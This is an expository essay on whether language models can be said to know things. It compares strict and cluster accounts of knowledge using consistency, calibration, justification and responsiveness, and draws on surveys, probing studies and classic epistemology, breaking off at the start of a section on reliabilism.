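# Conditions for attributing knowledge to AI systems: consistency, calibration, justification and response to counterevidence

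## What it means to say that an AI system knows something

To attribute knowledge is to describe someone or something as knowing a fact. People now routinely do this with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of human writing to produce text. Researchers write about a model's "internal knowledge" and its "knowledge gaps", and people who test AI systems report what a model knows about chemistry or law. Whether such reports are literally true is disputed. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. When asked whether current language models know things, 54% of the philosophers answered no and 11% yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. Some of the disagreement seems to be about what "know" means, since the two groups favoured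 somewhat different definitions of knowledge.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which city the Kirstenbosch botanical garden is in, and the chatbot correctly answers "Cape Town". Saying that the chatbot *knows* where the garden is means more than saying that it answered correctly, because a program that picked South African cities at random would also be right now and then. Someone who hears "it knows" will expect the chatbot to give the same answer tomorrow, and when the question is worded differently. They will probably also expect it to have some basis for the answer, and to keep that answer when a user merely sounds doubtful.

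Sometimes people expect none of this. A teacher who wonders how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want to count those who write "Vienna". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* uses this example to discuss "lightweight" knowledge, which requires only true belief. If the pupils know in that sense, the chatbot arguably does too, which leaves little to dispute. But most philosophers who accept a lightweight sense also accept a more demanding one, and they have tried to define the demanding one.

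### Truth, belief and justification

Their subject is propositional knowledge: knowing *that* something is the case, for instance that Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town. Knowing a person is a different matter, and so, on most accounts, is knowing how to ride a bicycle. The traditional analysis of propositional knowledge has three parts. A person S knows a proposition p if and only if all of the following hold:

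1. the proposition is true,
2. S believes it, and
3. S has justification for believing it.

The phrase "if and only if" means that each item on the list is necessary (there is no knowledge without it) and that the three together are sufficient (they guarantee knowledge). A condition can be necessary without being sufficient, as oxygen is for an ordinary fire, or sufficient without being necessary, as full marks are for passing an exam with a lower pass mark.

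Truth is the least controversial condition for knowledge. Nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election, because she lost, however sure some people were beforehand that she would win. The justification condition excludes beliefs that are true only by luck. A man who feels certain for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know it will, even if it does.

The belief condition is harder to apply. The analysis requires outright belief, which is close to being sure, but in 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a man who seems to know something without it. In a quiz on English history, Albert thinks he is guessing, yet he correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets most of the other questions right. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date but does not believe it. Others reply that he believes it tacitly, or that he doesn't know it after all. A chatbot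 that gives the right date and adds that it may be mistaken raises much the same puzzle, and philosophers also disagree about whether chatbots have beliefs at all. As a working substitute, Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing p when it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that meeting the three conditions is not enough for knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it, yet it seems wrong to say that he knew it. A chatbot could be in the same position if it said that Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town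 based on a web page about a different garden that also happens to be there.

Philosophers have tried to repair the analysis by adding a fourth condition or by replacing justification with something else, such as the reliability of the process that produced the belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, there is no consensus that any of these attempts has succeeded. Most epistemologists still regard truth, belief and justification as necessary, but there is no agreed full list of conditions to check an AI system against. Each condition can still be tested on its own, since a single convincing case of knowledge without it shows that it is not necessary.

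### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After the question about Kirstenbosch, the model might give "Cape" a probability of 0.95 and "Johannesburg" 0.02, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours more probable tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable one.

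The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across often trillions of words of text, which makes it good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Post-training then adapts it for conversation, using example dialogues and people's rankings of responses. The training objective does not fully describe what the model can do, and Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from this history that the model "only predicts tokens" and so cannot know or reason.

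A model can draw on its prompt as well as its weights to answer a question. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it responds, which may include the user's question, the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and documents that a search tool has fetched. A chatbot with a visitors' guide in its prompt can answer questions about a garden even if the garden never appeared in its training text.

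A model can give several answers to the same question. The obvious cause is sampling, which varies the answer most when no answer is much more probable than the others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

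Even at temperature 0, a model can respond to the same prompt with different texts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add rounded numbers. This changes the results slightly, and occasionally enough to change which token the model picks. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so texts can differ without giving different answers.

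The wording of a question matters more. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions, removed any rewordings that changed the meaning, and put the rest to 13 models with random sampling switched off. Overall accuracy mostly changed by five percentage points or less, but up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings drew conflicting results. Those are the worst figures across models and tests. The models are also no longer recent; GPT-4.1 was among the strongest. Changing the language has a similar effect. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models answered on average 52% of trivia questions correctly in some of six languages and wrongly in others.

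### Four properties that people expect of a knower

*Consistency* means giving answers that do not contradict one another across rewordings, negations and implications. In a small test reported in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B gave the same verdict on both versions of all ten reworded moral scenarios, with and without step-by-step reasoning. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B about platypuses, however, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. Taken strictly, these answers contradict one another, although "mammals do not lay eggs" could be read as a rule with exceptions. Consistency bears particularly on the belief condition, because it is hard to say which answer a model believes if its answer changes with the wording. Millière and Buckner report this as a standing objection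 to the idea that models have stable beliefs.

A system has good *calibration* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, because a system that is right only half the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 50%. In OpenAI's data from 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the pre-trained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. Those data cover the probabilities the model assigned to the options A to D, which may not match the confidence a chatbot states in words or percentages.

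*Justification* is whatever makes a belief well founded. *The Polite Liar* (2025) uses the example "Your package arrives Tuesday". A chatbot has support for this sentence if it has access to the carrier's tracking data, but not otherwise, even if the package does arrive on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether the believer must have access to the support. Internalists hold that justification depends entirely on states internal to the believer, such as the evidence it possesses. Externalists also count outside facts, such as how often the process that produced the belief produces true ones.

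Having good evidence is also different from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and comes to believe it is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street. A chatbot with the tracking data in its prompt could likewise produce "Tuesday" for some unrelated reason. Written reasoning does not always show whether the evidence was used. In *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), a model works out which town has the Fitzwilliam Museum. It chooses Cambridge because it connects the museum with the University of Cambridge and rules out Oxford, which has the Ashmolean. Those are decent reasons, but the text also includes the claim to have "seen pictures of it before", which sounds more like a habit of human writing than an account of where the answer came from.

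*Responsiveness to counterevidence* means revising an answer when good evidence counts against it, and keeping the answer when a challenge includes no evidence. A delivery chatbot is responsive if it changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" once the carrier posts a delay, but stays with "Tuesday" when the customer only types "Are you sure?". A chatbot is not responsive if it changes its answer from Cape Town to Johannesburg because the user sounds unconvinced, or if it repeats "Tuesday" after receiving the delay notice.

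People use the word "sensitivity" both for responsiveness and for the tracking condition that Robert Nozick defended in 1981, which is that if p were false, S would not believe p. This condition applies whether or not anyone presents new evidence. If the carrier's web page has frozen and will display "Tuesday" whatever happens to the package, a chatbot that reads the page may still be fully responsive, ready to revise its answer as soon as the driver reports a delay. But it fails the tracking condition, because without such a report it would answer "Tuesday" even if the package were not coming. In the garden case, the chatbot presumably meets the tracking condition, because if Kirstenbosch were in Durban, the guidebooks in the training text would have placed it there and the chatbot would answer "Durban". The same chatbot may nonetheless give way to the first user who objects.

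### What depends on the answer

An evaluator who reports that a model "knows medicine" is usually relying on an exam score, which mixes knowledge with luck. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks widely used to compare models and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting ignorance. On an exam of 1,000 questions with four options each, a model that knows 600 answers and guesses blindly at the other 400 will score about 700. If knowledge excludes lucky guesses, that score overstates what the model knows by about 100 questions, and the evaluator can't tell from the score which correct answers were guesses.

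Some researchers would rather not say that machines "know" things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute between cognitive scientists who credit models with a limited "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, and critics who think even this misleads people about the technology's limits. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that what matters for ethics and safety is the effect these systems have on people and on other systems, whether or not the systems can form justified beliefs. Yet they make trust depend on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. Testing for these still requires deciding how steady the competence must be and what should count as a good response to evidence, even if the word "know"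 is never used.

The right standard may also vary with the use. Faghih and colleagues separately count the questions a model answers correctly under every wording, which they treat as reliable knowledge, and those it answers correctly under at least one, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on its latent knowledge. The stricter count suits a medical assistant, because patients describe the same symptom in many ways and each of them needs a correct answer. An evaluator who wants to find out whether a model knows how to make a toxin has reason to use the looser count, since a malicious user can rephrase a request until something works. But the looser count also includes lucky guesses. A blind guesser with ten independent tries at a four-option question will pick the right option at least once 94% of the time. Lucky guesses are much rarer on open-ended questions, though still possible.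 A user who receives ten different recipes and cannot tell which one works has also gained far less than a user whose model gives the right recipe every time.

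## Must a knower meet every condition, or only enough of them?

Consistency, calibration, justification and responsiveness do not always occur together. A chatbot asked where Kirstenbosch is might answer Cape Town however the question is worded, base that answer on a good guidebook and revise it when the guidebook changes, yet report 99% confidence in everything it writes, including the many answers it gets wrong. On the *strict view*, a system knows a proposition only if it meets every condition, so this chatbot does not know where Kirstenbosch is. On the *cluster view*, knowledge is a bundle of properties that usually occur together, and a true belief needs enough of them, but not all, to count as knowledge, so the chatbot may well know.

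### The case for requiring everything

The main argument for the strict view is that if any one condition is dropped, someone who lacks knowledge can count as having it. Without the justification condition, for example, a lucky guesser could count as knowing. A man might feel certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails. He will answer "tails" however the question is worded, and if the coin does land tails, his belief is true.

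The consistency condition excludes a program that answers that a medicine is safe in pregnancy but, when the question is reworded, answers that it is dangerous. One of those answers is true, and the program may even have a reputable source for it, but a pregnant woman could not rely on the program to decide whether to take the medicine.

The bluffer fails the calibration condition. *The Polite Liar* concerns models of this kind, which assert things more strongly than their support warrants. It defines calibration as a match between the force of an assertion and the evidence for it, which is broader than a match between percentages and frequencies. A bluffer may have excellent evidence for one answer, but a listener can't tell that answer from the invented ones.

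The dogmatist has a true and well-founded belief but ignores all later evidence. Suppose the delivery chatbot keeps answering "Tuesday" after the carrier posts a delay notice, but the notice is mistaken and the package arrives on Tuesday. The answer was true all along, but the chatbot would have given the same answer if the notice had been correct.

These cases are not equally convincing. The bluffer goes wrong mostly in its other answers, so a critic can agree that it is a bad informant and still think it knows whatever it has good evidence for.

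Defenders of the strict view can also appeal to the purpose of the word "know". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Edward Craig suggested in 1990 that people use the concept of knowledge to flag reliable informants. Someone who hears that a system knows medicine will probably stop checking its answers. Each of the four impostors would let that person down in a different way, so the word "know" is not much use for flagging reliable informants if it might apply to any of them.

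People withdraw an attribution of knowledge when they find a failure. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor stops believing that the student has learned arithmetic and starts to suspect cheating or memorised answers. Critics of language models often reason the same way when a model fails on a slightly altered task.

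An evaluator also cannot assume that a system with one of the properties has the rest. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested language models on making compiled programs run better and on choosing the settings for a training run. Depending on the conditions, the models succeeded without a well-grounded explanation or gave one without succeeding. Chacón Sartori concludes that neither success nor well-grounded explanation is enough on its own to show understanding. Understanding may require more than knowledge does, but the result is still a reason not to infer one good property from another.

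### The case for requiring only enough

The strict view faces a problem because people often fail its conditions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss this "Moses illusion" along with a memory experiment in which participants study the words "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream" and "wake", and later report with confidence that "sleep" was on the list. The Moses illusion is a failure of consistency, and the false memory is a failure of calibration. Yet we don't conclude from these errors that the participants know nothing about the Bible or can't remember words.

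A knower can also lack justification, at least in the sense of having reasons to offer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people know that five plus five equals ten but have never tried to justify that belief and would not know how to begin. Animals offer no reasons at all. Fred Dretske preferred reliability to justification as a condition for knowledge partly because it makes better sense of what animals know.

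A defender of the strict view can answer some of these objections by applying the conditions only to the proposition in question. A false memory about a word list does not affect what someone knows about Noah. The Moses illusion is harder to set aside because it concerns the same fact the person knows. Grzankowski and colleagues explain such cases by distinguishing competence (a person's or system's internal abilities) from performance (what it shows on a given occasion). Distraction can spoil a person's performance. A language model that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry" usually does so because its input consists of tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. A single failure may therefore be compatible with competence, but this explanation needs separate evidence, or an enthusiast could use it to excuse every failure.

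The properties also come in degrees, while the traditional list treats each as present or absent. Immerman, in *The Threshold Problem, the Cluster Account, and the Significance of Knowledge*, describes seeing someone in the distance who looks like a friend. Immerman does not know at first who it is, but has known for a while by the time the friend is close enough to touch. The evidence improved gradually and at some point became good enough for knowledge. A theory of knowledge ought to specify roughly where that point is.

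Immerman sets two requirements for the threshold for knowledge. It must be neither so high that people know almost nothing nor so low that they know almost everything, and it must help to explain why knowledge matters. Immerman argues that most standard theories cannot meet both requirements, and by elimination arrives at a cluster account, on which knowledge needs truth, belief and *some* of a set of further properties. Philosophers have proposed many candidates for the set, including reliability, supporting evidence, the tracking condition, safety (the belief could not easily have been false) and the absence of defeaters (evidence that would take away the belief's justification).

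According to *clusters without cluster concepts* (2022), philosophers have used cluster concepts since the middle of the twentieth century for cases in which several criteria all seem relevant but none seems necessary or sufficient. If truth were merely one criterion among others, a system could know something false by doing well enough on the rest. Immerman avoids that result by requiring truth and belief, as does the moderate cluster view discussed here.

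### Three invented systems

The two views are easier to compare as rules. Let *c*, *k*, *j* and *r* be a system's scores between 0 and 1 for consistency, calibration, justification and responsiveness. Because the properties come in degrees, the strict view needs a minimum score *m* that counts as meeting a condition. The strict rule is then a conjunction:

S knows p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and *c*, *k*, *j* and *r* are each at least *m*.

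The cluster rule replaces the four minimums with one weighted total. The weights *w* add up to 1, and *θ* is the threshold:

S knows p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*k* + *w*₃*j* + *w*₄*r* ≥ *θ*.

Suppose three chatbots all believe, correctly, that Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town. Almanac is the overconfident chatbot from the start of the section. Compass is mediocre at everything. Granite has excellent sources but almost never changes an answer, whatever anyone shows it. The responsiveness score is the lower of two rates: how often the system revises its answer given good evidence, and how often it holds firm against empty challenges. Using the lower rate keeps Granite from getting half marks for almost never changing its answers. The calibration score must be based on many answers of the same kind, because a single answer cannot be well or badly calibrated. All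 the figures are invented.

| | Almanac | Compass | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Justification | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Responsiveness | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Strict rule, *m* = 0.70 | does not know | knows | does not know |
| Cluster rule, equal weights, *θ* = 0.75 | knows (0.78) | does not know (0.72) | knows (0.76) |
| Cluster rule, responsiveness counted double, *θ* = 0.75 | knows (0.80) | does not know (0.72) | does not know (0.63) |

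With equal weights, the strict rule and the cluster rule disagree about all three systems. Almanac and Granite fail the strict rule because each has one bad score, but they pass the cluster rule. Compass narrowly meets every minimum, but its total is too low for the cluster rule. So the strict rule is not always the more demanding one. If every score is at least *m*, the weighted total is also at least *m*, whatever the weights, so any system that passes the strict rule also passes the cluster rule as long as *θ* is no higher than *m*. Here *θ* is higher than *m*, which is how Compass can pass the strict rule and fail the cluster rule.

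The strict rule has no weights, but someone still has to choose the minimum, *m*, and the choice is arbitrary. A minimum of 0.71 would exclude Compass because of its calibration. Setting *m* at 1 would avoid an arbitrary choice, but it would deny knowledge to nearly everyone.

### Who sets the weights, and can one property make up for another?

If responsiveness counts double, Granite no longer qualifies as a knower, although nothing about Granite has changed. If calibration counts double instead, Almanac's total falls to 0.68 and it is excluded too. A defender of the cluster view therefore needs to explain where the weights come from.

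Craig's idea suggests a way to weight the conditions. If we use the concept of knowledge to identify good informants, then a property should count for as much as it matters to the people who rely on the informant. Almanac's overconfidence matters much more to a doctor who uses its stated percentages to decide which diagnoses to check than to a tourist who asks it about gardens.

The weights, and perhaps the threshold, would then depend on the use. Philosophers debate a similar question about human knowledge. In Jason Stanley's 2005 example, Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. When little depends on it, she says she knows the bank will be open this Saturday. When she has an urgent bill to cover, and her wife points out that banks change their hours, she says she doesn't know, on the same evidence. Stanley concludes that the practical stakes affect whether someone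 knows. Contextualists hold instead that the standard for the word "know" changes between conversations, as the standard for "tall" changes between basketball players and children.

Both positions are controversial. If stakes matter, Hannah could know the bank will be open but not know it if her bill were larger, which many philosophers find hard to accept. The difficulty is worse for a chatbot with millions of users, because the stakes differ between users at the same moment. The claim that Almanac "knows geography" would then have no settled meaning unless someone specified the purpose.

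A weighted total lets strength in one of the four properties make up for weakness in another, as a good essay makes up for a poor exam in a student's final grade. This is a more serious problem than choosing the weights. Reliability sometimes seems to make up for missing reasons, since someone who has always got sums like five plus five right hardly needs a proof. But no amount of consistency makes up for having no basis at all. The frozen web page is perfectly consistent because it displays "Tuesday" whatever happens to the package, and that consistency is part of what is wrong with it.

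Chacón Sartori's finding weakens the case for compensation, where strength on one condition makes up for weakness on another. If success is high where grounding is low, and vice versa, a system that gets results it cannot explain can have the same average score as one that explains well and then fails. Users could not tell from the average which kind of system they had.

The cluster view can limit how much a high score on one property compensates for a low score on another. It can multiply the scores instead of adding them, so that one score near zero greatly lowers the result. With the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four scores), Granite gets 0.56, Almanac 0.70 and Compass 0.72. Alternatively, it can set a low minimum for every property, say 0.25, and apply the weighted total above it. Granite then fails and Almanac passes, which probably matches most people's judgment.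 This hybrid is the most plausible version of the cluster view, but it includes the strict view's claim that complete failure on some properties rules out knowledge.

Neither rule solves Gettier's problem. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a method for making counterexamples to almost any list of conditions. It starts with a false belief that meets every condition except truth, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. Suppose the delivery chatbot has perfect scores and answers "Tuesday", but the carrier's scanner has logged a stranger's package, which is due on Tuesday, under the customer's name. The answer is false. Now suppose the customer's own package also happens to be due on Tuesday. The answer is now true and the scores are still perfect, so both rules count it as knowledge, but it doesn't look like knowledge. The method works as long as a system can have perfect scores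 and still be wrong, so adding more properties to the cluster doesn't help unless together they guarantee truth.

### Five definitions applied to one model

Crispin Sartwell defended the opposite extreme from the strict view in the early 1990s, arguing that true belief is enough for knowledge. The obvious objection is that a lucky guess would then count as knowledge. Sartwell replies that a guess is not a belief, because a person who believes something must also have related beliefs that fit with it, since "no belief stands in isolation". This reply deals with a contestant who picks an answer at random, but it works less well for a man who is certain that a coin will land tails, because he has plenty of related beliefs about coins and no reason for this one.

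Sartwell's view is the first of five that Fierro and colleagues adapted to language models in 2024. In plain words, their definitions are:

- *True belief:* the proposition is true and the model believes it in a demanding sense, which they write as "belief+".
- *Justified true belief:* the proposition is true, the model believes it in an ordinary sense, and the model or its inference can supply a rationale.
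- *Knowledge as basic:* the model has the proposition in its "knowledge bank", and no further analysis is possible.
- *Virtue:* the proposition is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief.
- *Prediction:* the model probably has true belief, in the demanding sense, in the proposition and in the relevant things that follow from it.

Fierro and colleagues based the third definition on the work of the philosopher Timothy Williamson, but it doesn't match his view well. Williamson holds that only truths can be known, whereas their definition does not mention truth. On the crudest reading, it implies that a model knows whatever it outputs. They themselves recommend using one of the other definitions.

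The demanding sense of belief is where the apparently easiest definition becomes the hardest. A system believes+ p if and only if:

1. it believes p in the ordinary sense of having high confidence in it,
2. it believes every proposition that follows from p, and
3. it believes no proposition that implies that p is false.

If the second condition is taken literally, nobody believes+ anything. In standard logic, every theorem of mathematics follows from every proposition, because there is no possible situation in which the proposition is true and the theorem false. Anyone who believes+ that Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town would therefore have to believe all of mathematics, including the parts that no one has discovered. Fierro and colleagues say that in practice a tester would have to check a large sample of consequences.

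Their worked example tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, knew that platypuses are mammals. They told the model to aim to be truthful and always took the most probable token. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, which follows from being mammals. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore failed the third condition and, by the first definition, did not know that platypuses are mammals.

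The model did know by the second definition. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the traits that make an animal a mammal (warm blood, hair or fur, milk for the young) and matched platypuses to them. The researchers judged the steps correct and accepted them as justification. The example did not test whether those steps produced the original answer.

The model also met the prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right. This verdict is generous, since the example checked only a couple of consequences. In their appendix, Fierro and colleagues suggest a threshold of 95% for belief in a claim's consequences, and a system that gets one wrong needs at least 20 right to stay above it. They did not test the model against the virtue definition, because there is no agreed way of telling whether a model's answer results from aiming at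 the truth.

So the same few answers count as knowledge on two definitions and as ignorance on a third. The model's explanation makes the failure look less serious. When asked a longer question, the model said that platypuses differ from "most other mammals" in laying eggs. Its flat "no" to a shorter question had given the rule without that exception.

The third condition itself also has a problem. To find the contradiction, Fierro and colleagues joined two separate answers into one belief. If a tester may do that, the model also believes that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. In standard logic, a contradiction like this implies everything, including that Paris is not in France, so one mistake about platypuses would mean the model knows no geography. The prediction definition avoids this by considering only *relevant* consequences. Researchers who alter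 a fact inside a model already run a similar test. After changing which football team Lionel Messi plays for, they check that the model also changes the league he plays in and the country he lives in, but not unrelated facts.

The model and the survey that accompanied the example are no longer current. Of the survey's 105 respondents, 50.4% considered themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists, with 2.3% choosing both and 10.5% neither. They read a story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated a statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "disagree" means a rating of 1 or 2, and "agree" means 4 or 5.

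| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | 47% agree, 33.9% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Virtue | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Prediction | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

The virtue definition scored highest among the philosophers and tied for first among the computer scientists, but nobody knows how to test it. The prediction definition may have scored low partly because its statement used the word "useful", which some respondents may have taken to mean that all knowledge had to serve a practical goal. The statement about true belief omitted the requirement that the belief fit with everything else the person believes, so the 49% of philosophers who disagreed with it were not rejecting Sartwell's full view.

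Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. Respondents were more divided on whether the same definition of knowledge should apply to humans and non-humans. Among the philosophers, 33% wanted a different definition for non-humans and 30% wanted the same one. Among the computer scientists, 44% wanted a different definition and 34% the same one. Both groups were more open to the idea that language models could know things in theory than to the idea that the models of the day did. On the theoretical question, 24% of the philosophers said yes and 33% said no, compared with 55% and 21% of the computer scientists.

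The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, and only about 38 of them were computer scientists. The computer scientists split almost evenly on whether current models know things, with a margin of one person. We also can't use the survey to choose between the strict view and the cluster view, because it didn't give respondents a cluster definition to rate.

### Standards for belief inside a model

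Every definition in the dispute except the "knowledge bank" requires belief, and a model's answers are shaky evidence of what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model instead. A language model turns each sentence into long lists of numbers, its internal activations, and somewhere among them there might be a pattern that marks the sentence as true or false. They set four standards for treating such a pattern as a belief:

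- *Accuracy:* it should mostly mark true sentences as true, on topics where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence:* it should respect logic and give the same result for sentences that mean the same. It should also extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- *Uniformity:* it should work in the same way across subjects, for numbers as well as for cities.
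- *Use:* the model should draw on it when producing text.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards do not include justification. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test and explains less of a model's success. A model that met all four standards would therefore satisfy the belief condition but might still lack knowledge.

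They treat the standards as matters of degree, although they call them requirements, which suggests the strict view. The better a pattern satisfies each standard, the more helpful it is to think of the pattern as a belief. They note that humans aren't perfectly coherent either. They give no weights or threshold, but they insist that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, and their evidence for this is some of the best support for having a list at all.

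The evidence comes from *probes*, small programs that read a model's activations and output whether the model takes a sentence to be true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy with impressive results, but their sentences were all affirmative, like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the method and on which part of the model the probe read. That is roughly what random guessing would achieve on an even mix of true and false sentences, even though the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

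The probes had found something other than truth, perhaps how well the words of a sentence go together, since "Paris", "capital" and "France" are related whether or not the sentence contains "not". On any list of settled facts, many properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, so a probe's accuracy on that list can't show which of them it detects.

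Coherence alone failed for a related reason. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues built a probe based on coherence, which a tester can check without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer who is confident that it is even must doubt that it is odd. The method turned out to be fragile. A coherent pattern need not be a pattern of the model's own beliefs, because what most Westerners believe is also largely coherent, and so is everything that is true in some imaginary world.

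A model may have beliefs that a bad probe fails to detect. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity in the models themselves. They also tested whether a model used the supposed truth pattern by altering it while the model judged a sentence. If the model's judgements reliably get worse, it was probably using the pattern. Doing well on other conditions should not make up for failing this test, because a pattern that the model never uses is not one of its beliefs, however accurate and coherent it may be.

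### Williamson's objection to both views

The strict and cluster views both assume that knowledge consists of simpler properties and that the only question is how to combine them. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, rejects this assumption. Philosophers had established that knowledge requires truth, and perhaps belief, and they expected to complete the definition by adding whatever was missing. Williamson calls this a fallacy. Being coloured is necessary for being red, but the only conditions that would narrow "coloured" to "red" already mention red. Similarly, every parent is an ancestor, yet nobody understands parenthood as ancestry plus something else. If anything, we explain ancestry in terms of parenthood, since an ancestor is someone at the far end of a chain of parents.

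This "knowledge first" approach treats knowledge as a basic state of mind, and seeing that it is raining or remembering that it rained as specific ways of knowing. Truth, belief and justification may all be necessary for knowledge without being components that together make it up.

Williamson concedes that this does not prove that every list of conditions must be wrong, since one might happen to match knowledge in every possible case. But Williamson sees no reason to expect such a list, and the record since 1963 supports this, as philosophers have kept finding counterexamples to increasingly complicated definitions. Williamson adds that people care a great deal about the difference between knowing and not knowing, and it is hard to see why they would if knowledge were an "ad hoc sprawl" of conditions.

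That last point seems to hurt the cluster view most, since a weighted total with a threshold is about as sprawling as a definition can get. Immerman agrees that the account will be complicated, but argues that some correct account must exist. Otherwise two people could be alike in every other respect, including their reliability and evidence, yet differ in whether they know something. This is a good argument that knowledge depends on other facts, but it does not show that the dependence takes the form of a weighted total, or that anyone could write it down, since the correct account might be an endless list of particular cases.

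The disagreement matters more to an evaluator when a system passes the tests than when it fails one. If consistency is necessary for knowledge, a system that contradicts itself about platypuses does not know the fact in question, and Williamson can accept that too. But if knowledge is not the sum of its necessary conditions, a system could pass a test for each of them and still not know the fact.

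## Is reliable correctness enough?

A much shorter list of conditions is possible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, the simplest reliabilist account of knowledge is that S knows p if and only if:

1. p is true,
2. S believes p, and
3. a reliable process produced the belief.

A reliable process is one that produces mostly true beliefs. If any true belief produced by a reliable process counts as knowledge, then a chatbot that correctly answers "Cape Town" when asked where Kirstenbosch is knows where it is, as long as it reached the answer in a way that usually works. It would know this even if it couldn't explain the answer or reported 99% confidence in everything.

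The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces similar ideas back to Frank Ramsey. His account, published in 1931 after his death, counts a belief as knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. In 1973 David Armstrong compared beliefs that reliably indicate the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, which a thermometer can do without giving reasons.

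### The case for reliability

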